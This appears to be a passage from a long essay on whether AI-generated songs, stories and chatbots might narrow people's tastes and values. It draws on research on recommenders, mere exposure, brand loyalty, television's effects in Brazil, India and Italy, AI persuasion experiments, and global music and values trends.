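Collaborative filtering can't recommend a new AI song, because nobody has played it yet. This helps explain how services can receive huge numbers of uploads without much change in what people hear. Unknown musicians have the same problem, and they now compete with far more unplayed songs for whatever chances a service gives newcomers.

A platform that generates its own songs can put them in its playlists until they have a record of plays that collaborative filtering can use. In the model with two songs, an early lead sometimes gave the less popular song most of the plays permanently.

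A platform could also generate a different song for each listener, which would make some measures of diversity misleading. In the earlier example, six fans of jazz, folk and metal played three songs between them when they used a personal recommender. If each of them got a personal AI song instead, no two people would share a song, and diversity measured by a simple count would double from three songs to six.

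But the AI songs might all sound similar. Suppose human songs from different genres are 0.6 apart on an embedding measure, and the AI songs are 0.2 apart. With the three human songs, two listeners picked at random have different songs four times out of five, so the average distance between what they hear is 0.48. With the six AI songs, it is 0.2, less than half that. If the model instead tailored songs to each fan so closely that the songs were more than 0.48 apart, the listeners would hear more varied music than before. Play counts would be the same in both cases.

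*The Washington Post*'s experiment with AI answers is an early test of software that both selects and writes what people see. Each reader's topics became more varied but also more similar to other readers' topics, as in Aridor and colleagues' model. But the answers drew on the newspaper's own articles, so we can infer little from the experiment about what would happen if software invented the material.

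Recommenders that only select works also leave the rest of the catalogue in place. When Spotify's trial ended, people could still play any podcast that the personal lists had left out. But Chaney and colleagues pointed out that companies such as Amazon and Netflix were already using data on customer behaviour to decide what to produce, so recommendations could eventually affect which works exist. A television series takes months or years to produce, but a generative model can make a song in moments, so a platform could quickly produce more of whatever its recommendations had made popular. If musicians who made other kinds of songs then lost their audiences and gave up, a better recommender could help people find their old songs, but those musicians would no longer be making new ones.

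## How exposure forms tastes

People may come to like a song because they hear it often, or they may play it often because they already like it. Records of plays can't separate the two. In Spotify's podcast trial, two weeks of different recommendations seemed to change tastes little, but years of exposure might change them more. Whether a taste has changed also depends on the definition of taste, and economists have defined it in very different ways.

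### Stable tastes and a growing skill

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, argue that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and much the same from person to person. In their view, someone who listens to more and more opera has become better at enjoying it, but her tastes have stayed the same.

In this theory, people don't want recordings for their own sake. They combine music with their own time and skill to produce enjoyment, which Stigler and Becker call music appreciation. In simplified notation, the appreciation a person gets in year $j$ is

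$$M_j = M(t_j, S_j), \qquad S_j = h(M_{j-1}, M_{j-2}, \ldots, E_j)$$

where $t_j$ is the time she spends on music, $S_j$ is her "music capital", or skill at enjoying it, and $E_j$ is the effect of her education. A larger stock of capital makes each hour of listening more rewarding, and past enjoyment adds to the stock.

Suppose a newcomer to jazz needs two hours of listening to get as much enjoyment as an experienced listener gets in one. If both value their time at \$20 an hour, the same enjoyment costs the newcomer \$40 and the experienced listener \$20. As the newcomer learns, her cost falls and she listens to more jazz, just as she might buy more coffee if it became cheaper. Stigler and Becker expect the habit to grow most strongly in young people, who have more years to use the skill.

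Stigler and Becker acknowledge that nobody can prove this directly, and ask economists to judge the approach by how much it explains. The approach does encourage economists to look for a cause instead of just saying that tastes have changed. But almost any change in someone's habits could count as a change in skill, which makes the theory hard to refute. Stigler and Becker also use "taste" for something deeper than what a person likes and chooses, so in the everyday sense of the word, the jazz listener's taste has changed.

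Under their theory, a teenager who hears mostly AI pop would get better at enjoying it but remain a beginner with other music. Her listening could narrow as much as if her underlying tastes had changed. She could still learn to enjoy other music, but that would take more effort than playing another song of the kind she knows.

### Preferences that people pick up

Bowles (1998) argues in *Endogenous Preferences* that markets and other economic institutions help create the preferences they serve. People are born liking sweet things and disliking pain, but they learn most of their adult likes and dislikes. Sometimes they do so on purpose, as when someone tries to develop a taste for classical music because its fans seem to enjoy it. More often, Bowles thinks, people acquire a preference the way they acquire an accent, by living among others who have it.

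Bowles also argues that an institution has changed people's preferences, and not just their circumstances, only if they carry the new behaviour into other situations. Suppose an office canteen serves only curry. An employee who eats it every day may have no alternative, but if she changes jobs and still looks for curry at lunchtime, she has probably learned to like it. Bowles admits that little of the evidence for the effects he describes would convince a determined sceptic.

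Both theories imply that what people heard in the past affects what they choose now, so evidence of such an effect can't show which is right. They differ more over how to judge whether people are better off. In Stigler and Becker's theory, a person's underlying tastes are a fixed standard for comparing two kinds of culture. If Bowles is right, exposure can change that standard too. A listener brought up on AI pop might sincerely prefer it, but would have preferred folk songs if brought up on those instead.

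Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, offer a framework that accommodates both ideas. Preferences depend on people's surroundings, their past behaviour and what they find easy to do, so skill is one cause of preferences rather than an alternative explanation. They argue that a recommender can change preferences by first changing behaviour, but they present no new data on the size of the effect.

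### Seeing a picture again

The mere exposure effect is the tendency to like things more after repeated contact with them. Robert Zajonc made it famous in 1968, and later experiments found it with shapes, nonsense words and other things that people had no particular reason to like. In 2003 the psychologist James Cutting tested whether it also applied to great paintings.

Cutting arranged 132 Impressionist pictures in pairs, with the two pictures in each pair by the same artist and similar in style and subject. He and an assistant then counted how often each picture appeared in books in Cornell University's libraries. Students preferred the picture that appeared more often 59 per cent of the time, although they recognised fewer than 3 per cent of the pictures.

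Children aged six to nine showed no preference for the more common paintings, though they should have preferred them too if publishers print better paintings more often. Cutting then tried to reverse the effect. During a term of lectures, he showed another class the rarer picture of each pair four times and the more common one once, for about two seconds each time. These students chose the more common picture 48 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent in an earlier class that hadn't seen the slides. That is a substantial change for a few seconds of viewing, though Cutting compared classes from different years instead of dividing one class at random.

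In a later article, *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism*, Cutting says he doesn't think exposure is the main reason some paintings are famous. Early purchases by collectors, places in museums and publicity all helped make them famous, and exposure then helps keep them popular. He leaves open how much the paintings' quality matters, because he has no way to measure quality.

In *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) report an experiment testing whether exposure also makes people like bad art more. The paintings were by John Everett Millais, a respected nineteenth-century English artist, and Thomas Kinkade, an American whose glowing landscapes many critics despise. According to the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*, more than 100 students took part. Some saw pictures once or several times during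 their classes, while a control group saw none in class. Both groups then rated all the pictures.

Exposure made students like Kinkade's paintings less. It didn't have that effect on Millais's paintings, and according to the university's account, students liked those more. Meskin and colleagues conclude that the effect of exposure depends on artistic value. Seeing a picture again may give people time to notice its flaws.

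Cutting accepts that exposure may work differently for bad art but objects that one artist can't represent all of it. Kinkade and Millais differ in period and style as well as quality, so a fair test would need at least two good artists and two bad ones from the same period. It is also hard to say which artists are bad, and three members of the research team chose Kinkade using their own judgement.

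When planning a follow-up study, Meskin and colleagues considered using Armen Eloyan's paintings as examples of bad art, but dropped them because they began to like the pictures. If researchers remove every bad painting that people come to like, exposure will appear to increase liking only for good art.

### Songs wear out

People replay songs far more often than they choose to look at the same painting again, so music services have better records of the effects of repetition. *Discovery Dynamics* (Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin, 2022) found that Deezer users' interest in newly discovered songs tended to rise over the first few plays, peak and then fall. *Ex2Vec* (2023) reports the same pattern for new albums, but a decline from the first recorded play for classic rock, presumably because many listeners had heard those songs elsewhere and were already past the peak.

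These listeners chose whether to replay a song, so the pattern may partly reflect who kept listening. Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing the music for everyone. In one experiment by Gold and colleagues, summarised in *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), people generally preferred melodies of moderate complexity. People liked the fragments less overall after hearing them repeatedly, but still preferred moderate complexity.

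Repetition can turn people against a song without changing the kind of song they like. Someone tired of one dance track may look for another with the same beat.

### Thousands of similar works

Most studies of mere exposure present people with the same item repeatedly. With AI, people might instead hear a thousand songs once each, all in much the same style. This would change their tastes only if it also made them like similar songs they hadn't heard.

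There is some evidence that exposure can form tastes. Cutting describes an experiment by Monahan, Murphy and Zajonc in which people came to like the Chinese characters and polygons they had seen and, to a smaller extent, new ones of the same kind. Cutting suggests testing this with art by showing people many landscapes by Alfred Sisley, then asking how much they like other Sisley landscapes. Researchers could do the same with AI music by playing people songs from one generator, then asking them to rate unfamiliar songs from that generator and from others. But people might also get bored with unfamiliar songs of the same kind, and after a hundred similar songs, some might start looking for something different.

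The mere exposure effect may also be fragile. In one experiment in *The Roles of Implicit and Explicit Memory on Aesthetic Experiences of Visual Art* (Smith, 2025), people saw some abstract paintings three times before rating them. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average liking was 2.97 for the repeated paintings and 2.98 for new ones. A separate group rated how much the paintings moved them, and gave the repeated ones an average of 2.96 and the new ones 3.19. Repetition raised neither average, even though Smith had chosen the 20 paintings that gained most from it in an earlier study.

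This was perhaps a weak test. People also rated Chinese characters only slightly higher after five repetitions, although earlier researchers had found a clear effect with them. And three brief views on a screen are a poor substitute for growing up with a style of art.

Smith also used surrealist landscapes made with the image generator DALL·E 2. In a first study of 88 people, repeatedly seeing an AI picture made them more likely to think a person had made it. The effect disappeared in a larger sample, so there is little reason to think familiarity makes AI art seem human-made.

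The Kinkade result may not apply to mediocre AI work. If exposure lowers liking only for works that people find bad, it could still make people like competent but unoriginal ones more. Readers in Li and colleagues' experiment, for instance, preferred the more uniform AI stories. Most AI songs on Deezer are less likely to affect people's tastes, because hardly anyone hears them even once.

Stock images may have more influence. They appear in advertisements, brochures and news articles, where people see them without paying much attention. Cutting's students preferred the widely printed paintings even though they rarely recognised them, so such exposure could affect people's tastes. Nobody seems to have tested whether it makes people prefer the look of AI pictures.

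### What people buy after they move

Grocery purchases provide some of the best evidence on how long the effects of past exposure last. In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences* (2012), Bart Bronnenberg, Jean-Pierre Dubé and Matthew Gentzkow combined shopping records from about 38,000 American households with information about where people had lived. The leading brand of a product often differs between states. People who move have the same products and prices available as their new neighbours, so lasting differences in what they buy probably come from their past.

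On average, people who moved between states immediately closed about 60 per cent of the gap between the two states' buying habits. The rest closed so slowly that half of it remained after more than twenty years. Suppose a coffee brand has 60 per cent of the market in one state and 40 per cent in another. People who moved from the first state to the second would at first give the brand about 48 per cent of their purchases, and two decades later they would still give it about 44 per cent.

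This passes Bowles's test, because people kept their old preferences after they moved. Stigler and Becker could reply that the movers had built up capital in particular brands, but enjoying one coffee more than another doesn't seem to require any skill.

If tastes in music worked the same way, a sudden increase in AI songs on playlists would immediately change what people played, but much of their old taste would last for decades. Listening figures from the first year would exaggerate how far tastes had changed. Young listeners would have fewer old habits to slow the change, and if they grew up with AI songs, removing the songs later wouldn't quickly change what they liked.

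People buy the same coffee for years without tiring of it, but Deezer's listeners lost interest even in songs they had enjoyed. Listeners may therefore form a more lasting preference for a style than for any particular song.

### Parents and the wider society

Tastes and values also pass from one generation to the next. In *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (2001), Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier explain how a minority can keep its culture even though its children grow up surrounded by the majority.

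In their model, everyone has either trait A or trait B, such as one of two religions. Let $q$ be the share of people with A. Parents with A pass it on directly with probability $d_A$, and parents with B pass theirs on with probability $d_B$. A child who doesn't take the parents' trait copies a random member of society instead. The share with A in the next generation is then

$$q' = q + q(1-q)(d_A - d_B)$$

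If both kinds of parent are equally successful, the shares stay the same. If one kind is always more successful, its trait eventually takes over.

Bisin and Verdier assume that parents want their children to share their trait, but that teaching it takes effort. Minority parents try harder than majority parents, because a child who copies a stranger will probably pick up the majority trait.

Suppose that parents' chance of success is 0.8 times the share of people who have the other trait. When 90 per cent have A, parents with A succeed 8 per cent of the time and parents with B 72 per cent. A's share falls to about 84 per cent in the next generation, then to about 77 per cent, and eventually approaches 50 per cent. If one group cared more about passing on its trait, the shares would settle at a different level, but both traits would survive.

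The model says nothing about AI, but changing one part of it illustrates what AI works might do. Suppose that children who don't take their parents' trait copy it from AI works instead of from other people, and that 90 per cent of those works show A. The equation becomes

$$q' = q\,[d_A + 0.9(1-d_A)] + 0.9(1-q)(1-d_B)$$

These numbers are invented and don't estimate the effect of any real system. If 60 per cent of people start with A and all parents succeed half the time, A's share rises to 75 per cent after one generation and 82.5 per cent after two, and tends towards 90 per cent. In the original model, it would have stayed at 60 per cent. Making all parents more successful only slows the change. If they succeed 90 per cent of the time, A's share rises to only 63 per cent after one generation, but it still tends towards 90 per cent.

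Extra effort by minority parents makes a lasting difference. If parents with B succeed in passing on their trait 80 per cent of the time and parents with A still succeed half the time, A's share settles near 78 per cent. The chance that two random people have different traits, a measure of diversity between people, then falls from 48 per cent to about 34 per cent, compared with 18 per cent when A reaches 90 per cent. If parents with A stop trying because their children pick up A from AI works anyway, A's share settles near 64 per cent, and most of the original diversity remains.

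The 90 per cent figure has to describe what children actually see and hear. A would spread less if repetition put children off it. Children also copy their friends, which would reduce the influence of AI works unless those friends had learned from the same works.

Parents may also make less effort to pass on some traits than others. Many care deeply whether their children share their religion, but few would work as hard to pass on a preference for folk music over metal, and some teenagers avoid whatever their parents play. The parental effort that preserves minority traits in Bisin and Verdier's model may therefore protect musical tastes less than religious or moral values.

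## Whether stories and entertainment change values

Evidence that exposure forms tastes doesn't show that it forms values. Much of the evidence about values comes from studies of television, which reached some places years before others. If the order of arrival had little to do with what people already believed, researchers can compare places that had a channel with places that didn't have it yet, in what economists call a natural experiment.

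### Small families on Brazilian television

At the birth rates of 1960, the average Brazilian woman would have had 6.3 children in her lifetime. By 2000 the figure was 2.3, although the government never had a policy of reducing births. During those years the television network Globo spread across the country. Its evening soap operas, or novelas, showed much smaller families than most viewers had. In 115 novelas from 1965 to 1999, 72 per cent of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children, and 21 per cent had only one.

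*Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) used the gradual spread of Globo's signal to estimate the network's effect on births. According to Conversable Economist's summary, *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012), Globo lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.5 percentage points, or 5 per cent of the average. This is about the same effect as 1.6 extra years of schooling, but it accounts for only about 7 per cent of the overall fall in fertility.

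Globo probably didn't just expand into areas where families were already shrinking. Brazilian governments gave out broadcasting licences largely as political favours, and La Ferrara and colleagues found no fall in births before Globo's signal reached an area.

The novelas themselves seem to have mattered, not only the arrival of television. The arrival of SBT, a rival network that relied on Mexican and American programmes, had no significant effect on births. Brazilians didn't generally see those programmes as realistic pictures of their own society. Globo's effect was stronger for women close in age to that year's main characters. In areas with Globo, there was a 33 per cent chance that the 20 most popular baby names included a main character's name from that year's novelas, compared with 8.5 per cent elsewhere.

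Having fewer children is a change in behaviour, and the census that La Ferrara and colleagues used did not record attitudes. Some women may have come to think differently about what makes a good life, while others may always have wanted only two children and learned from the novelas that people would accept it.

In an experiment in Rwanda, reported in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (2009), Elizabeth Levy Paluck compared communities that listened to a radio soap opera about reconciliation with others that listened to one about health. The reconciliation programme changed what listeners thought their society expected of them, and some of their behaviour, but did little to change their personal beliefs.

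### Cable television in Indian villages

*The Power of TV* (2009), by Robert Jensen and Emily Oster, used a survey that asked about attitudes directly in 2,700 households across 180 Indian communities in three successive years. Cable television reached 21 of these communities during the survey. In the year it arrived, women became less accepting of husbands beating their wives, less likely to prefer sons and more independent in household decisions. They also had fewer pregnancies.

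*All You Need is Cable TV?* (Iversen and Palmer-Jones, 2018) reanalysed the data and reproduced most of these results. The survey asked women whether each of six reasons for a beating was acceptable. Cable lowered the number they accepted by an average of 0.16, equivalent to about one woman in six rejecting one more reason.

That result is weaker than it first appears. Jensen and Oster described one question as being about a wife whose family fails to provide the expected jewellery, but interviewers had asked about a wife who misuses household money. When Iversen and Palmer-Jones left that question out, the effect fell by a third and was only marginally significant. The share of women who rejected all six reasons didn't change.

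Cable also had almost no effect on women without any schooling, who made up 54 per cent of the sample. In villages with cable, about 57 per cent of them watched television at least once a week, compared with 84 per cent of women with some schooling. If less viewing were the whole explanation, cable should still have had about two thirds as much effect on them as on women with some schooling, but the estimated effect was less than a fifth as large.

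Only 21 villages in the survey gained cable, which left it little power to detect effects of this size, so Iversen and Palmer-Jones warn that even the significant results may be false positives. Women in households without a television also gained some independence as soon as cable arrived. They may have watched at a neighbour's house, or something else may have been changing in those villages at the same time. The Indian study is suggestive, but it is much weaker evidence than the Brazilian one.

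### Light entertainment and voting in Italy

Silvio Berlusconi's television network, Mediaset, reached some parts of Italy earlier than others in the early 1980s. Until 1985 it showed only light entertainment. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) found that Berlusconi's party did better among people with early access in his first election, in 1994. The difference lasted for five elections, almost two decades.

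Heavy viewers, especially the very young and the elderly, accounted for the effect. People who had access to Mediaset as children were less civic-minded as adults and did worse on measures of cognitive ability. Durante and colleagues think this made them more receptive to Berlusconi's populism.

Voters can switch parties without changing their principles, so a change in votes doesn't necessarily show a change in values. Civic-mindedness is closer to a value. The programmes didn't need to include arguments against it to weaken it, perhaps because people watched them instead of doing something else. A search of AI-written stories for political slant could miss this kind of effect.

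### How AI-made culture differs from a new channel

Unlike most AI works, these channels offered something new, reached a large part of the population and had few competitors. Globo made nearly all of Brazil's novelas, and a typical one had 60 to 80 million viewers. Most AI-assisted ebooks have a handful of reader ratings and compete with millions of other books.

But Globo's influence came from its novelas as a group, nearly all of which showed small families. If a few models write many of the new stories and give their characters similar lives, readers could get a consistent message from thousands of books, even if each book has a small audience. So far, researchers have found similarities mainly in the plots, ideas and wording of AI works. The effect on values depends more on whether the stories present similar views on questions such as what children owe their parents.

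An AI model learns from existing works, so the values in its stories will be familiar to people whose culture supplied most of those works but may be unfamiliar elsewhere. A language with few novels could get thousands of AI-written ones within a year, and its readers would be in much the same position as villagers who had just got cable television.

Competition between messages may matter most. Iversen and Palmer-Jones point out that even the convincing studies of television don't measure its effect when people also receive competing messages. AI can produce those messages as easily as the original ones. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes experiments in four countries, which found that chatbots could win over voters in either direction, often moving opponents by ten percentage points or more. If AI stories are as mixed as human ones, many of their effects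 could cancel out.

### Writing with AI and arguing with it

The most direct experiments on AI and opinion use writing assistants and chatbots, not stories. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, as did their answers to a survey afterwards. The assistant only suggested text, but people who accepted a suggestion presented its argument as their own. The survey didn't measure how long the change lasted.

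*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested open persuasion. In the main experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then had a text conversation with a person or an AI system that argued for it. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat. AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

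Most of that advantage seems to come from how much the models wrote. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Fiction rarely contains lists of checkable claims, so models may not have this advantage when they write novels.

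People's attitude to AI may also make them easier to persuade. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which a model argued with people about questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in persuading software. People may argue back more on weightier subjects, such as the death penalty.

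The changes also fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36 to 42 per cent of a conversation's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of Mediaset lasted far longer, but it followed years of viewing rather than a conversation of about 14 minutes.

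In an experiment with 3,160 people, one openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot changed attitudes more than eight weeks of covert persuasion did (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). One group spent eight weeks with a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, or 21 percentage points.

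The covert chatbot could argue its position only when economic policy came up, and most people probably don't discuss that with a chatbot very often. Jakesch and colleagues' assistant, by contrast, made suggestions while people were writing about the issue on which it was biased. The small effect over eight weeks may therefore reflect how few arguments people saw rather than how well they resisted them.

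Still, a model's political leaning alone may not change anyone's mind. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models persuaded people when researchers told the models to argue for a side, but had no detectable effect in ordinary informational conversations. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that AI persuasion has worked outside experiments. One likely reason is that few people will spend 15 minutes arguing about policy with a chatbot unless they are paid.

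Entertainment doesn't have that problem, since people gladly spend whole evenings on it. But none of these experiments used stories, so they can't show what a year of AI-written fiction would do. A closer test would give people AI-written serials that differ only in how the characters live, much as the families in Brazil's novelas differed from real Brazilian families, and ask about their values months later.

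### When the average moves but the differences remain

Even a large effect on the average person's values wouldn't show that values had narrowed. Suppose half the population rates the importance of obeying one's parents at 30 out of 100, and the other half rates it at 70. The table shows how four kinds of influence would change these ratings.

| What happens | New ratings | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
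| Nothing | 30 and 70 | 50 | 40 |
| Everyone moves up 10 points | 40 and 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Everyone moves a quarter of the way to 50 | 35 and 65 | 50 | 30 |
| Everyone moves a quarter of the way to 80 | 42.5 and 72.5 | 57.5 | 30 |
| Each half moves 10 points away from the other | 20 and 80 | 50 | 60 |

If everyone moved towards 50 and disagreement fell by a quarter, a study that measured only the average would detect no change. It would detect a change if everyone moved up ten points, even though people would disagree as much as before.

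When a yes-or-no opinion gains support, the effect on diversity depends on how many people already held it. If support for a policy rises by 21 points from 50 to 71 per cent, the chance that two random people disagree falls from 50 to 41 per cent. If the same 21-point rise takes support from 30 to 51 per cent, the chance rises from 42 to 50 per cent. A new idea therefore makes a population more diverse at first if nearly everyone used to agree, and the television studies are mostly about new ideas.

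The main results of all these studies are average effects, but some also show which groups changed most. In Brazil, Globo had its strongest effect on poorer and less educated women. Since women with more schooling tended to have fewer children, the novelas probably made family sizes more alike across social classes. In India, only women with some schooling changed their attitudes. If they were already less accepting of violence, which seems likely, cable widened the gap between their attitudes and those of women with no schooling.

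Hackenburg and colleagues' results are more like the Brazilian ones. Everyone who discussed a given policy heard arguments for the same side. AI raised agreement by 8.7 points more than human persuaders did among people who had agreed relatively little with the policy at the start, and by 3.7 points more among those who had agreed more. It therefore brought the two groups about 5 points closer together than human persuaders did. This may be partly because people who already agree have less room to move up the scale.

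The covert chatbot in Velez and colleagues' experiment argued against whatever each person believed, pushing supporters and opponents of the policy towards each other. If two equal groups had average opinions 0.8 standard deviations above and below the overall average, and everyone moved 0.034 standard deviations towards the other side, the spread of opinion would fall by less than 3 per cent. A move of 0.36, the effect of the open conversation, would reduce it by about a quarter. A chatbot that strengthened each user's existing view would instead push the groups apart. A company that wants people to keep using its chatbot has more reason to let it agree with them than to make it argue.

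## Whether shared media make cultures more alike

Television changed some people's lives within Brazil and India, but shared media may also make people in different countries more alike. Governments have worried about this for decades. During trade talks in 1993, the French culture minister, Jacques Toubon, called American entertainment a threat to the nation's soul, and France won the right for European countries to keep their import quotas. Researchers now have enough data to check how far such fears came true.

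### Half a century of pop charts

*Pop Internationalism* (Ferreira and Waldfogel, 2010) uses pop charts from 22 countries that together account for about 98 per cent of world spending on recorded music. The charts run from 1960 to 2007, though some countries' records start much later. Charts give rankings, not sales, so Ferreira and Waldfogel assumed that the number-two song sold half as much as the number one, the number three a third as much, and so on. They also looked up where each artist came from.

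People buy far more music by artists from their own country than they would if everyone had the same tastes and music crossed borders freely. Economists call this home bias. Without it, a country's artists would have the same share of sales everywhere, roughly equal to the country's share of the world economy. Between 2003 and 2007, Austria had 0.9 per cent of the 22 countries' combined output, but Austrian artists had 9.6 per cent of music sales in Austria. Foreign artists still had about nine tenths of sales there, so home bias doesn't mean that most of the music people buy is local.

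Distance and language also affect what people buy, so Ferreira and Waldfogel separated their effects with what economists call a gravity equation:

$$\ln T_{ij} = \alpha \ln d_{ij} + \beta L_{ij} + \delta H_{ij} + a_i + b_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $T_{ij}$ is the sales of country $i$'s music in country $j$, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them. $L_{ij}$ is 1 if they share a language and 0 otherwise, and $H_{ij}$ is 1 when $i$ and $j$ are the same country. The terms $a_i$ and $b_j$ allow for some countries selling or buying more music overall, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is what remains unexplained. Local music sells $e^{\delta}$ times as much as otherwise similar foreign music.

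| Period | Home bias ($\delta$) | Sales of local music compared with similar foreign music |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 1.96 | 7.1 times |
| 1970s | 1.03 | 2.8 times |
| 1980s | 1.12 | 3.1 times |
| 1990s | 1.77 | 5.9 times |
| 2000–2007 | 2.58 | 13.2 times |

Home artists' share of all music sales rose from less than 50 per cent in the 1980s to almost 70 per cent in 2007, though in 1985 these figures might have suggested that national tastes in music were disappearing. That share depends heavily on the United States, because Americans buying American music made up more than half of it. But the estimates in the table, which don't give large countries extra weight, show the same recovery.

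Ferreira and Waldfogel considered three possible causes: MTV, which began in 1981 as a single American channel but launched regional and national versions from 1987; internet access, which spread from the mid-1990s; and quotas in France, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that made radio stations play a minimum share of local music. Home artists did better where more people had internet access, but the same pattern appeared in sales from five years earlier, which the internet couldn't have affected. The evidence for MTV was also weak. Radio quotas passed the same check against earlier sales. Ferreira and Waldfogel estimate that a quota of 40 per cent, like France's, would raise the local share of sales by about four fifths, for example from 25 to 45 per cent.

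A local artist may still make foreign-sounding music. A Swedish singer who records in English counts as Swedish, and a French rapper counts as French. Ferreira and Waldfogel tried to measure how often artists outside the United States used American styles, but their genre data covered only 6.5 per cent of the French artists in the French charts. Their results therefore show that musicians in many countries kept their audiences, but those musicians may still have come to sound more alike.

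Fears of American dominance are harder to dismiss in film than in music. In 2001 Hollywood took 64 per cent of box-office revenue in the European Union. Ferreira and Waldfogel point out that a film costs far more to make than a song, which favours producers with a large home market. If AI makes films much cheaper, small countries could make more of their own, although those films might still follow Hollywood's conventions.

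### Jennifer and Jason

A person can buy a foreign record without foreign culture changing anything else in their life. Choosing a child's name is a more lasting decision and costs nothing, so it is a good measure of taste. In *Exposure to foreign media and changes in cultural traits*, Disdier, Head and Mayer (2010) compared the names of babies born in France with the names of performers and characters in the songs, films and television programmes that French parents encountered.

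In an article for VoxEU, they report that appearing in the media raised the popularity of a name that was new to France by 62 per cent. The increase was 10 per cent for a name whose bearers were 15 years old on average, and there was none for a name that people associated with the over-thirties. Jason, for example, didn't appear in the official French statistics until 1969, the year the actor Jason Robards appeared in *Once Upon a Time in the West*. It got another large boost in the 1990s from *Beverly Hills, 90210*. Jennifer gained popularity quickly from a few appearances in the early 1970s, but much heavier exposure in the 1990s raised its popularity less, because by then Jennifers were no longer children.

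Disdier and colleagues then simulated a France without foreign media. At most 5 per cent of the babies born between 1967 and 2002 would have had a different name, which is a small effect for 35 years of imported entertainment. Each French child named Jason made France a little more like the United States, but while the name was rare, it also made French children's names more varied, much as Cowen argues trade does.

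The VoxEU article also describes a 2007 survey in which people who thought their traditional way of life was being lost outnumbered those who thought it was still strong by at least three to one in Canada, Britain, France and Germany. Yet most people in all four countries liked American music, films and television. Those who saw a loss may have been wrong, or they may have had in mind changes that don't show up in names and music.

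### Streaming brings the world's music to everyone

Way, Garcia-Gathright and Cramer (2020), researchers at Spotify, found in *Local Trends in Global Music Streaming* that home bias, the preference for local music, rose on the service even though subscribers could play foreign songs at no extra cost. In download sales, it had been falling since 2006. The researchers analysed more than three trillion streams from 2014 to 2019 and estimated trends for the 51 countries where Spotify had operated throughout. Their estimates imply that people played local music about 14 times as much as similar foreign music at the start and about 19 times as much by the end. Listeners also increasingly favoured music from nearby countries and from countries that shared their language.

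Part of such a trend could come from changes in who used Spotify, because people who joined later tended to prefer local music. But Way and colleagues found that home bias also rose among people who had joined in the same year.

Between 2017 and 2020, the number of different songs in Spotify's top 200 charts for 39 countries grew, and hits that reached many countries became rarer. Groups of countries with similar charts, such as Spain and the Latin American countries, tended to become more similar internally and more distinct from other groups. WIPO's *The Sound of Diversity*, which covers iTunes charts in 17 markets from 2013 to 2022, reports that local music's share rose in some countries but not in others.

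More recent evidence suggests convergence, at least between two rich Western countries. In *The Sound of Streaming*, Wohlrabe and Wolf (2026) measured eight features, such as loudness and danceability, of hit songs in the United States and Germany from 1977 to 2025. Since the mid-2010s, week-to-week changes in the two charts have become much more closely matched, partly because the charts share more songs. But even songs that charted in only one country have become more alike in sound. The match is closest for features that depend on how producers make a recording, and weakest for those that depend on language.

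Hits in the two countries could change in the same way without becoming more alike, for example if both got louder by the same amount. The finding that songs exclusive to each country sound more alike is therefore stronger evidence that the charts are converging. It also gives some support to the suspicion about French rap, that music can keep its local performers and language while its sound becomes international.

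### Values move apart

The World Values Survey has asked people about morals, religion, family and politics since 1981. By 2022 it had questioned about 406,000 people in 76 countries that took part at least twice. Over those four decades, national averages moved further apart on 27 of the 40 values questions included in every round, even as American films, satellite television and the internet reached most of the world. If shared entertainment made values more alike, those averages should have drawn closer together.

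The largest changes concerned personal freedom. The spread of national averages grew by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 61 per cent on euthanasia and by 42 per cent on whether children should learn obedience. In each country's first survey, 39 per cent of Australians and 32 per cent of Pakistanis chose obedience as an important quality in a child. In the latest results, 18 per cent of Australians and 49 per cent of Pakistanis did.

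Much of the divergence came from rich Western countries changing faster than others, and wealth alone doesn't explain it. Between 2000 and 2020, income per person rose from about \$25,000 to about \$50,000 in both Canada and Hong Kong. But on a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them widened.

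As with Spotify's charts, neighbours became more alike while regions moved apart. The link between how close two countries are and how similar their values are became about twice as strong over the period. Worldwide, most of the divergence happened in the earlier rounds of the survey and slowed after that. Disagreement within countries rose in some and fell in others, with no general trend. So on these questions there is no sign that values narrowed before 2022, either between countries or within them. But forty questions can't cover everything people value, and the survey may miss groups such as indigenous peoples.

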